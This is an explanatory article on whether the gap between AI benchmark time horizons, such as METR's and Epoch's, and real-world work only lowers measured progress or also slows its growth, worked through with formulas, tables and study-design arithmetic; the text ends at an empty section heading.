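# Does the gap between AI benchmarks and real work lower the level of progress or also slow its growth?

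## Benchmark trends and the gap to real work

AI systems do worse at real jobs than their benchmark scores suggest. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a set scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI systems with one another and with earlier ones. Scores have risen steeply for years, and many forecasts of what AI will do next extend that trend. If the gap between benchmark scores and real work stays the same size, those forecasts will come true somewhat late, but if it grows as scores rise, they could be wrong by much more.

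Raw benchmark scores are poor measures of long-term trends because each test covers a narrow range of difficulty. Systems of different ability can all score zero on a very hard mathematics exam or all get full marks on an easy one. Many tests go from too hard to too easy within a couple of years of their release. Researchers address this by putting many tasks or tests on a common scale. The main scale in the debate over real work measures tasks by how long they take people.

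### From test results to a time horizon

A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025).

METR first set out to measure how long people take to do 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four file names belongs to a shell script, take seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, using rules inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes. Rewriting parts of a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs faster on graphics chips takes eight hours. METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years'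 experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and recorded more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by people who succeeded at it, except for 21 tasks whose lengths the researchers estimated themselves.

Then the AI systems tried the same tasks, about eight times each, and a program scored the results. Every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For tasks with a sliding score, the researchers set the threshold for success at human performance.

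For each system this gives a cloud of points, with success common on short tasks and rare on long ones. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1) through the cloud:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms are base 2, so their difference is the number of doublings between the horizon and the task length. Each system has its own fitted h and β. When t equals h, the difference is zero and the formula gives one half, so h is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

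Suppose a system has a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.6. The formula gives it a 77% chance of success on a half-hour task, which is two doublings shorter than the horizon, and a 23% chance on an eight-hour task, which is two doublings longer. For an 80% chance, the task must be about 24 minutes long, a fifth of the 50% horizon. This is close to the real pattern, as Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The curve treats every doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty, but according to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, this assumption breaks down between about 2 and 30 minutes.

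The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take people, but they are often misread as how long a model can work alone. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the paper's co-authors, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon is given as 4 hours and 50 minutes. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% therefore reflects both luck from run to run and stable differences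 between tasks that take people equally long.

### The trend, its level and its growth rate

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% time horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from the spring of 2025, reached 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, using a logarithmic vertical axis on which each doubling takes up the same height. The points fell close to a straight line, which on such an axis means exponential growth. From the line's slope, they estimated that the horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240).

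The doubling time has since fallen to about 3.6 months, according to METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

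The level, or intercept, of such a line is how high it stands at a given date, and its growth rate, or slope, is how fast it rises on a stated scale. Either can be wrong while the other is right. Kwa and colleagues trusted their growth rate more than the horizon of any single model, presumably because a flaw in the task suite can affect all models alike. If the suite contains tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, which raises the whole line without changing its slope. Even if the absolute measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still point to systems that do days or weeks of software work within a decade.

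The same reasoning applies to real work only if the error there is also one of level, meaning that real work holds back each generation of models by about the same factor. Whether it does is the point in dispute.

The other common scale is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining scores from many benchmarks into a single number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It fits a logistic curve much like METR's, but estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores instead of from how long tasks take humans.

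### How test tasks differ from paid work

METR raised the gap between benchmarks and real work when it announced the time horizon. It wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the AI systems of early 2025 could not reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear how their fast-rising capabilities corresponded to effects in the world.

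Benchmarks differ from real work partly because of what makes a good test item. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with results that a program can score, so that comparisons between people and machines are fair and cheap to repeat. Few jobs meet these conditions. The goal may be vague, or the worker may have to deal with other people and with circumstances that change halfway through. Often no automatic check exists, and a single mistake can be expensive. These features are usually called messiness, and METR describes its own tasks as much "cleaner" than economically valuable labour.

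Benchmark tasks also differ from real work in context. The professionals whose times set the task lengths started each task without prior context and with much the same instructions as the AI. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelance contractor two hours. Someone who has worked on the project for a year might need far less time. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not show that a system can do an experienced employee's day of work, even in software engineering. Outside software engineering, METR expects horizons to vary over several orders of magnitude.

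Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work and compared the results with the standard Epoch sets for its employees. None of the six met that standard, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the ECI's benchmark rankings. The tasks came from one small research organisation, however, and the test did not include models from a year or two earlier, so the results cannot show whether the shortfall has been growing or shrinking.

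### Parallel lines or diverging lines

The deployment discount is the ratio of benchmark capability to real-world capability at a given date. If a system's horizon is 40 hours on benchmarks and 4 hours on real work, the discount is tenfold.

Benchmark performance and real-world capability can be drawn as two lines on the logarithmic plot, with real-world capability below. If the gap is constant, the lines are parallel, so the discount stays the same and real-world capability follows the benchmark line at a fixed delay. If the gap is widening, the lower line is less steep, and both the discount and the delay grow every month.

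In a hypothetical example, the real-work horizon is one-tenth of the benchmark horizon today, and the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If the gap stays constant, the real-work horizon also doubles every 3.6 months. In the widening-gap version of the example, the real-work horizon doubles every 7.2 months.

| | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark horizon | 40 hours | 400 hours | 4,000 hours |
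| Real-work horizon, constant gap | 4 hours | 40 hours | 400 hours |
| Real-work horizon, widening gap | 4 hours | 13 hours | 40 hours |

A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, which take 12 months at 3.6 months each. If the lines are parallel, real work therefore reaches every milestone a year after the benchmarks do, and a forecaster could keep the benchmark trend and add a year to each date. If the lines diverge, the tenfold discount grows to about a hundredfold in two years. It takes until then for real work to reach the 40 hours that benchmarks show today, so the delay has grown from one year to two, and it keeps growing for as long as the two rates differ.

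Measuring the gap between benchmarks and real work at one date, however carefully, can't show whether the gap only lowers the level of progress or also slows its growth, because today's figures are the same in both cases. Only measurements at several dates can distinguish them.

In their original paper, Kwa and colleagues found little evidence that progress was slower on the somewhat more realistic tasks they tried. But they did not rule out that it is meaningfully slower on the range of tasks an AI would have to master to automate software engineers' jobs. Their caution was reasonable, since a program could score even the messier tasks in their main suite.

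The question has become more pressing as the benchmark trend has sped up. In November 2026, MIT Technology Review described the central issue as how far progress on verifiable tasks, whose results can be checked quickly and automatically, carries over to work where success is harder to measure, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some commentators think the question is already settled. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% time horizons estimated from ECI scores with OpenAI's published figures on its own staff's use of AI. He found the benchmark-based horizon 33 times as long and argues that the gap is growing every month.

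If the lines were parallel, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about a year and a half at the current doubling time. Naam's claim that they diverge matters more, but the evidence for it is weaker. The OpenAI figures he uses for growth run from June to October, barely longer than one doubling of the benchmark trend. His benchmark figures are also converted from one scale to another. Ho and colleagues found that the two scales track each other closely, but a small error in the slope of the conversion could make the gap appear to widen or close.

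## Lower level or slower growth: definitions, scales and how much data it takes

Naam's 33-fold gap is the ratio of two time horizons at one moment, and the dispute is over how such a ratio changes from month to month. Let h_bench(t) be the benchmark horizon of the best systems at date t, and h_real(t) their horizon on real work. The deployment discount d(t) is the first divided by the second. In logarithms,

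log h_real(t) = log h_bench(t) − log d(t)

With logarithms to base 2, each term is a number of doublings, and a growth rate is a number of doublings per month. Real-world capability then grows at the benchmark rate minus the growth rate of the discount, d. If d is constant, it changes only the level of real-world capability, and the gap stays the same. If d grows, real-world capability grows more slowly than benchmark capability, and the gap widens. If d shrinks, real-world capability grows faster than benchmark capability, and the gap narrows.

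Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is about 0.28 doublings a month. A discount that doubles every 7.2 months cancels half of that growth, so the real-work horizon doubles every 7.2 months. A discount that doubled every 3.6 months would cancel all of it, and AI systems would make no progress on real work. If they are making some progress, the discount must be growing more slowly than that.

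A long forecast depends more on the growth rate than on the level, as an example from Kwa and colleagues shows. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a working month of 167 hours. At one doubling every 218 days, reaching a working month would take about 4.8 years. If the true horizon is half as long, it would take one more doubling, or 0.6 years, whereas if the doubling time is twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years.

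The gap could widen for a year and then hold steady, leaving the two lines parallel again but further apart. Evidence that it widened during 2026 is therefore weak evidence about 2030 unless there is also a reason to expect the widening to continue.

### When the discount depends on capability

The discount may grow because the systems improve, whatever the date. A simple version is a power law:

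h_real = c · h_bench^γ

Here c and γ are constants. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line with slope γ, so the real-work growth rate is γ times the benchmark growth rate. If γ is 1, the gap is constant. If γ is 0.5, the real-work horizon only doubles when the benchmark horizon quadruples, and its doubling time is twice as long. If γ is above 1, the gap is closing.

A power law and a discount that grows steadily over time can look identical until benchmark growth speeds up or slows down. If benchmark horizons double every 7 months and real-work horizons every 14, the data fit a power law with a γ of 0.5, but they also fit a discount that doubles every 14 months whatever the benchmarks do. If the benchmark doubling time then falls to 3.6 months, the real-work doubling time falls to 7.2 months under the power law. Under the time-based discount it falls to about 4.8 months, because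 all of the added benchmark growth carries over to real work.

### Percentage points, ratios and log-odds

Many studies report success rates instead of time horizons, and then whether real work shows slower growth or only a lower level can depend on the scale. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 40% to 80% while the score on a matching set of real work rises from 20% to 40%.

| Scale | Gap at the start | Gap at the end | Verdict |
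|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 40 | Widens |
| Ratio of success rates | 2 | 2 | Constant |
| Ratio of failure rates | 1.3 | 3 | Widens |
| Log-odds | 0.98 | 1.79 | Widens |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. On that scale, the benchmark score gains 1.79 and the real-work score gains 0.98. These four numbers can be correctly described as real work doubling, just like the benchmark, or as the gap doubling.

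The opposite mistake is also easy to make. Suppose real work always divides the odds of success by four, which is a fixed shift of −1.39 in log-odds. This is a pure level shift, yet the gap in percentage points first grows and then shrinks:

| Benchmark success | Real-work success | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 7 |
| 50% | 20% | 30 |
| 67% | 33% | 33 |
| 90% | 69% | 21 |
| 99% | 96% | 3 |

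A researcher who studied the years when the benchmark score rose from 10% to 50% would see the gap quadruple, while one who studied the rise from 50% to 90% would see it narrow by a third.

When Kwa and colleagues split their tasks by messiness, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the tidier and the messier half between January 2023 and May 2025. Equal gains in percentage points can be unequal in log-odds, depending on where each half started. For example, a rise from 50% to 90% on the tidy tasks would be a larger gain in log-odds (2.20) than a rise from 20% to 60% on the messy ones (1.79). But if the tidy tasks had gone from 30% to 70% and the messy ones from 10% to 50%, the messy tasks would have gained more.

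METR's own data look very different on different scales. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a critique posted on a forum, pointed out that o3 scored 66% on the task suite, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. Measured by time horizon, the same results make Opus 4.5 about twice as capable as GPT-5 and three times as capable as o3. A METR employee replied that the exponential trend arises largely because task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, while raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. Each doubling of the time horizon therefore corresponds to a roughly equal gain in score.

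In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) modelled mathematically a different gap, between the most expensive AI models and cheaper ones. They assumed that both kinds of model keep gaining computing power exponentially, but at different rates. The gap must then eventually shrink to nothing on any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, but it can last or grow for ever on a measure without one, such as the time horizon. When they plotted METR's trend on both kinds of measure, the expensive models' lead in time horizon grew steadily, while their lead in success rate on tasks of fixed length grew for a while and then shrank.

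Their proof applies to benchmarks and real work only if both success rates approach the same ceiling. If AI still can't do some real tasks, say because nobody wrote down what the client wanted, part of the gap will remain in percentage points too.

The right scale depends on the use. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers with coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible within that interval. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task at a tolerable risk of error. The first engineer has little left to gain as accuracy nears 100%, while the second can keep benefiting indefinitely as agents handle longer tasks.

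The logarithm of the time horizon is the natural scale for judging whether benchmark trends overstate the growth of real-world capability, because the disputed forecasts extend a straight line on that scale. Using log-odds will usually lead to the same answer, because in METR's logistic formula a shift of s in log-odds multiplies the horizon by 2^(s/β), where β is the steepness of the curve. With a β of 0.6, dividing the odds by four makes the horizon about five times shorter, whether it started at an hour or at a month.

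The two may no longer agree if real work has a different β from the benchmark. Suppose systems gain 1.2 in log-odds on both. If β is 0.6 for the benchmark and 0.4 for real work, the benchmark horizon doubles twice and the real-work horizon three times, so real work would seem to be catching up. A low β means that success falls only gradually as tasks get longer, so length is a poor guide to difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by Nguyen and Fithian, cites research that found this weak link between length and success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A large proportional increase in the time horizon for such work may therefore reflect a small improvement.

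Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others, even on METR's own tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If real work has the same flat stretch, a real-work horizon crossing it would rise quickly while a benchmark horizon already measured in hours grew at its usual rate, and the gap would appear to close. The scale holds up better over the whole range. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly from its results, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling got numbers almost identical to METR's. This agreement may not continue beyond 30 hours, where the task suite ends.

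### A constant delay or a constant factor

People often describe the gap as a delay, saying, for example, that real work runs a year behind the benchmarks. A delay of L months is a factor of 2^(L/T), where T is the benchmark doubling time in months. A 12-month delay is a factor of 4 if horizons double every six months and a factor of 10 if they double every 3.6 months. A constant delay and a constant factor are equivalent as long as growth is steadily exponential, but once the doubling time changes, only one of them can stay constant.

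The difference matters now because the benchmark trend has sped up. Suppose the benchmark doubling time suddenly drops from 7.2 months to 3.6, and real work always follows 12 months behind. Before the change, the discount is a factor of about 3. For the next year, benchmark horizons grow at the new rate while real-work horizons still grow at the old one, and the discount climbs to 10. Then real-work horizons speed up too, and the discount stays at 10.

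A study confined to that year would find real-work horizons doubling half as fast as benchmark horizons, as a power law with a γ of 0.5 predicts. Extrapolating from that finding would be a serious mistake, because the slowdown would disappear within months. The same temporary effect could explain any widening of the gap that researchers measure soon after an acceleration.

If the factor is instead constant, faster growth shortens the delay. A tenfold discount means a delay of about two years when horizons double every 7.2 months and about one year when they double every 3.6 months.

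### When higher reliability is only a level shift

A 50% chance of success is too low for most jobs, so one might expect the horizon that matters in practice to grow more slowly than the headline figure. Whether it does depends on β. Setting the success rate in METR's formula to 80% and solving for the length of the task gives

h_50 / h_80 = 2^(ln 4 / β) ≈ 2^(1.39/β)

The ratio depends only on β, so it stays the same only if β does. In that case, requiring 80% reliability lowers the whole line by a constant factor, about 5 for a β of 0.6, and doesn't change the growth rate. If β rises from one generation of models to the next, the 80% horizon grows faster than the 50% horizon, and if β falls, it grows more slowly.

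The effect is larger at stricter reliability standards. At 99% reliability the exponent is 4.6/β, so if β is 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. If β rose to 0.8, the 80% horizon would grow by an extra 0.6 doublings and the 99% horizon by an extra 1.9.

In METR's original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, which suggests that β hardly changed. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the fitted curve has only two parameters and results at every level of success help to determine both, so the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate (METR, 2026). Nguyen and Fithian's work gives better support. The model predicted results on held-out tasks better with one β for all systems than with a separate β for each, on 11 of 12 measures. In *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum thread on what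 a changing β would lead to, one participant called the trend in β noisy.

The speaker in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, presented the matching growth rates as a puzzle. Fogelson and colleagues describe a simple model that may explain them. Suppose a task consists of independent steps, each with a small probability ε of a fatal error. The longest task that a system completes with probability q then has about −ln(q)/ε steps. Halving the error rate doubles this length at every level of reliability, and the 50% horizon is always about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. The real ratio is four to six, perhaps because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, which makes the success rate fall more gradually as tasks get longer.

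METR expects horizons at still higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but according to its measurements page, checking this at 99% would take many more tasks, and very short ones. A few broken tasks could also spoil the result. The constant ratio is therefore an extrapolation at the reliability many employers would want.

This assumes that the required reliability stays the same. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, another forum post, compares AI systems with the success rate of METR's human professionals instead of a fixed 50%. That horizon has risen much more steeply than METR's. One likely reason is that people also fail more often on long tasks, so the required success rate falls as the horizon grows. In paid work, the required rate could well rise with task length instead. If clients accept an 80% success rate on an hour's work but demand 99% on a month's, the useful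 horizon will grow more slowly than the 50% horizon, even with a constant β.

### How many models a study needs

Suppose researchers measure the real-work horizons of several models and fit a straight line to their logarithms. The standard error of the slope, which is the typical size of the error in the estimated growth rate, is

σ / √Σ(t_i − t̄)²

where σ is the typical error in each log horizon, t_i is the release date of model i and t̄ is the average release date. Smaller errors and more models both help. Spreading the same number of models over twice the time halves the standard error.

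If ten models are released at even intervals over 18 months, the squared distances from the average date add up to 330, whose square root is about 18.2. If each horizon is uncertain by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, σ is log₂ 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. The standard error of the growth rate is therefore 1.2/18.2, or about 0.066 doublings a month. The table compares this error with two ways real work might lag behind benchmark horizons that double every 3.6 months, treating the benchmark rate as known exactly.

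| Real-work doubling time | Shortfall in growth rate (doublings a month) | Shortfall in standard errors | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 months | 0.139 | 2.1 | 56% |
| 5 months | 0.078 | 1.2 | 22% |

A difference counts as detected here if it passes the conventional 5% significance test, which requires a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. The study would detect the difference between doubling times of 3.6 and 7.2 months only slightly more than half the time, and it has little chance of detecting the difference between 3.6 and 5 months. That smaller difference would still matter to a forecaster, because after three years the real-work horizon would be about one-seventh as long as the benchmark trend implies, even before counting any gap that existed at the start.

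The factor of 2.3 comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. An error as large as the usual spread between people's times moves the horizons by that factor. Such an error would shift all the models together, so treating it as a separate error for each model is an assumption, but its size is reasonable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which corresponds to a standard error of a factor of about 1.9. A test on real work with human graders and fewer tasks could easily be noisier.

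Uncertainty about the benchmark trend adds only slightly to the total uncertainty if that trend is estimated from enough data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes METR's estimate of a doubling every 131 days since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. This implies a standard error of about 0.024 doublings a month, roughly a third of the error for the real-work trend.

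Errors that affect every model equally do not change the slope. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although allowing for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If half of the variance in the example above were common to all ten models, the standard error would fall to 0.047 and the chance of detecting a 7.2-month doubling time would rise to about 84%. The chance of detecting a 5-month doubling time would still be under 40%.

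Errors that differ between old and new models are more dangerous, because collecting more data does not remove them. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, describes correcting a mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. The correction lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%. A 20% drop is a third of a doubling, and spread over 18 months it equals about 6% of the current growth rate. ErnestScribbler suggests that the doubling time itself could also be wrong if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks. Only METR has the data to test this.

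Researchers can estimate γ without release dates by plotting each model's real-work horizon against its benchmark horizon and measuring the slope. Ordinary regression would bias this estimate towards a widening gap, because random error in the benchmark horizons flattens the fitted line. With the ten models above and an independent error of a factor of 1.9 in each benchmark horizon, a true γ of 1 would be estimated at about 0.75. The real-work doubling time would seem to be 4.8 months when it was actually 3.6.

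### What a decisive study needs

In the best design, the same models do the same tasks, a program scores each result as a benchmark would, and experts judge whether they would accept it. Researchers can then calculate each model's discount and fit a line to the discounts directly, so that errors common to both standards cancel. Comparisons of automatic tests with software maintainers' verdicts come close to this design, but their standard errors still limit what researchers can conclude about growth.

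The experts also have to be consistent. When Kwa and colleagues had people grade code written to resolve issues from one of METR's repositories, maintainers' scores had correlations of 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for outside contractors. Experts should grade old and new models' work together, without knowing which is which. Otherwise, if their expectations rise as AI improves, the gap will seem to widen.

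Researchers should also choose the scale before they see the results. Otherwise, with success rates, they could try points, ratios and log-odds until one gave the answer they expected. If they use log horizons, they should report β for both kinds of work, because a difference in β can create a trend in the gap.

The tasks must not be ones that users picked for the AI, because people hand over harder work as systems improve, and this can hide progress completely. In METR's formula, the success rate depends only on β and the ratio of the horizon to the task length, so if the horizon and the task length both double, the success rate stays the same. This makes a changing mix of tasks a serious problem for AI companies' logs. Those logs are large, but they often cover short periods. With one reading a month for five months and the error assumed above, the standard error of the growth rate would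 be 0.38 doublings a month, which is larger than the benchmark growth rate.

Finally, the models must span a long period. With one model every two months, an 80% chance of detecting a 7.2-month doubling time requires about 12 models over 22 months, and the same chance of detecting a 5-month doubling time requires about 18 models over 34 months. Getting the same precision within 18 months would require about 67 models. A longer span also helps to distinguish a lasting difference in growth from the temporary one that follows an acceleration. Even then, the shape of the trend may stay uncertain. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reports that four different curves fit METR's benchmark data equally well but give very different forecasts.

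Researchers don't have to wait three years for this, because they can run older models on new tasks. But some early models are no longer available, and Kwa and colleagues had to use the closest substitutes for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The bigger obstacle is that a single set of tasks would have to cover the full growth in benchmark horizons, which is about 700-fold in 34 months at the current pace, for example from 10 minutes to nearly 120 hours. METR's suite already gives unreliable results above 16 hours.

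## Reasons the gap might stay constant, widen or close

Few studies meet these requirements so far, so forecasters also argue from the likely causes of the gap. Anson Ho described three causes in *Where's my ten-minute AGI?* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI. The best AI systems of the time had a time horizon of about an hour, and most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people still wrote their own. Ho accepted that some people underused AI but thought the systems' limits mattered more.

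One cause of the gap is that METR's tasks come mostly from software, so its horizons may not apply to other fields. Another is reliability. Real tasks often need a success rate of 95% or more, and extending METR's curve to 99% cuts a one-hour horizon to under a minute. The third is missing context. Ho gave the example of an email he received about a job. An AI system could write a fluent reply, but it lacked information about whether he wanted the job or when he was free to talk.

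Ho put more weight on the seven-month doubling time than on the one-hour level, but some of these causes could affect growth too. Ho cites a speculative calculation that chess programs already had time horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s. Chess programs kept improving for decades without getting better at office work, so tasks from an unrepresentative field can mislead about growth as well as level. As long as the success curve keeps its shape, reliability affects only the level. Missing context could affect either, depending on whether better models also handle it better.

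### One ability behind many scores

If a single general ability lies behind all kinds of work, raising it should improve performance on benchmarks and in real jobs together. Epoch AI looked for such an ability in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum captured about half of the variation, and its weights were all positive. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found median correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 between pairs of benchmarks, whether or not both came from the same field. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, said in an interview that working on a model's mathematics also makes it better at legal reasoning.

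Newer models, trained with more computing power, do better at almost everything, and this alone would produce high correlations. Even a perfect correlation would not show that two horizons grow at the same rate. If real-work horizons doubled once for every two doublings of benchmark horizons, the logarithms of the two would be perfectly correlated while the gap kept widening. A shared ability keeps the gap constant only if real work depends on it as strongly as benchmarks do.

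Epoch AI's analysis contrasts a "deep" world, where developers can only raise one underlying ability, with a "contingent" world, where they have to work on each skill separately and happen to work on many at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. A second, weaker pattern in the data slightly favours the contingent world. Anthropic's Claude models were unusually good at agentic tasks and less good at vision and advanced mathematics, which matches the company's priorities. A better test would be a benchmark that resembles nothing in the training data. If scores on it did not rise with the general component, the case for one deep ability would be much weaker.

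### Handicaps that stay the same size

Steve Newman, who writes about AI, treated the effects of missing context and stricter reliability requirements as constant when he estimated how far METR's trend was from practical use. Outside contractors had taken 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to do the same tasks, largely because they did not know the code. Newman used a factor of 10 for context and 5 for raising the success rate from 50% to 80%. Together, these make the useful horizon 50 times shorter. Making up that difference would take 5.6 doublings, or about 40 months at the seven-month doubling time he assumed and 20 months at the current pace.

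The context factor will not stay fixed if insiders have a bigger advantage on longer projects. They may have one when decisions in the sixth month depend on what people learned in the second. METR could check this by timing staff and newcomers on both short and long tasks.

For reliability, there is a simple model in which the handicap has to be constant. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. This matches the model of independent steps that Fogelson and colleagues describe, with minutes in place of steps. Success then decays exponentially with task length, like a radioactive substance:

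P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

Here t is the length of the task and T is the agent's half-life, which is also its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The horizon at any success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the half-life, so the 99% horizon is always 1/69 of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon therefore reaches today's 50% horizon after 6.1 doublings, which take about three and a half years if horizons double every seven months, or 22 months at the current pace.

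*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared success at different task lengths for 36 combinations of model and kind of task. Geometric decay, which is exponential decay counted in steps, fitted best in 28 of them. In the other eight, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failed. When success drops this sharply, the 99% horizon is almost as long as the 50% horizon. If new models increasingly fail in this way, the reliability handicap will shrink.

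Ord has since given up the constant failure rate. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's original model. If k is below 1, the failure rate appears to fall as a task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, and Ord put the typical value at about 0.6 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. At that value, the 99% horizon is only about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, and the delay at the current pace is three years. The gap is much larger than in the original model but still constant, because k has changed little as models have improved.

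The size of the gap for work that needs high reliability is very uncertain. The Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's logistic curve for another seven, yet the two curves give very different 99% horizons. The Weibull curve's shape parameter, k, was 0.37 for METR's human professionals. If AI systems moved towards that value, their 99% horizon would fall further behind their 50% horizon, so a steady fall in k would suggest that the gap was widening for such work.

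A k below 1 could mean that agents become more reliable as they go, or that the tasks are a mixture of easy and hard ones, each with its own constant failure rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such a mixture can produce the same curve. The ratio between the horizons depends only on the shape of the curve, so the handicap is the same under either explanation. Zhao's experiments are a bigger problem for the idea of identical steps. When two open models had to do twice as many steps, their accuracy fell even on the early steps that the short and long versions shared, partly because the longer version had a longer prompt.

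### Errors that multiply and errors that add

In a model of independent steps, small gains in accuracy per step can produce large gains in task length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, put this in a formula:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Here p is the chance of getting one step right, s is the required success rate for the whole task and H is the number of steps. If s is 50%, a model with 90% accuracy per step can manage about 7 steps, one with 99% accuracy 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy 693. The first improvement is 9 percentage points and the second is only 0.9, but each makes the longest feasible task about ten times longer. Scores on short tests can therefore level off while horizons keep growing exponentially.

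The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that models never correct a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by giving models a list of words, each with a number, and asking them to keep a running total as words came up. One model, Qwen3-32B, was nearly perfect on the first step but had less than a 50% chance of getting through the fifteenth without an error. Accuracy on later steps fell further when the researchers planted wrong answers in a model's history. Models that reason before they answer did not have this problem, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in one go.

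If a model's error rate is higher in real work by a constant factor, compounding lengthens the real-work horizon by the same proportion as the benchmark horizon. Suppose a step of real work goes wrong ten times as often as a benchmark step. If each new generation of models halves both error rates, both horizons roughly double, and the real-work horizon stays at about a tenth of the benchmark horizon.

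But some failures may have causes that a better model cannot remove, such as a client's unstated preference, and these add to the model's own errors. Suppose the model's own errors limit it to a 40-hour horizon on benchmarks, and missing information alone would impose the same limit on real work. If each cause produces failures at a constant rate, the real-work horizon is 20 hours. If better models raise the benchmark horizon to 400 hours, the real-work horizon rises only to about 36 hours, and it can never exceed 40. The gap grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of 11.

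Missing context is therefore a fixed handicap only if better models get proportionally better at finding the information, guessing it or asking for it. Researchers could test this by sorting failures by cause. The share due to missing information should stay the same from one model generation to the next if those failures shrink in proportion to the others, and should rise if they stay constant while the others shrink.

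### Training on what a program can check

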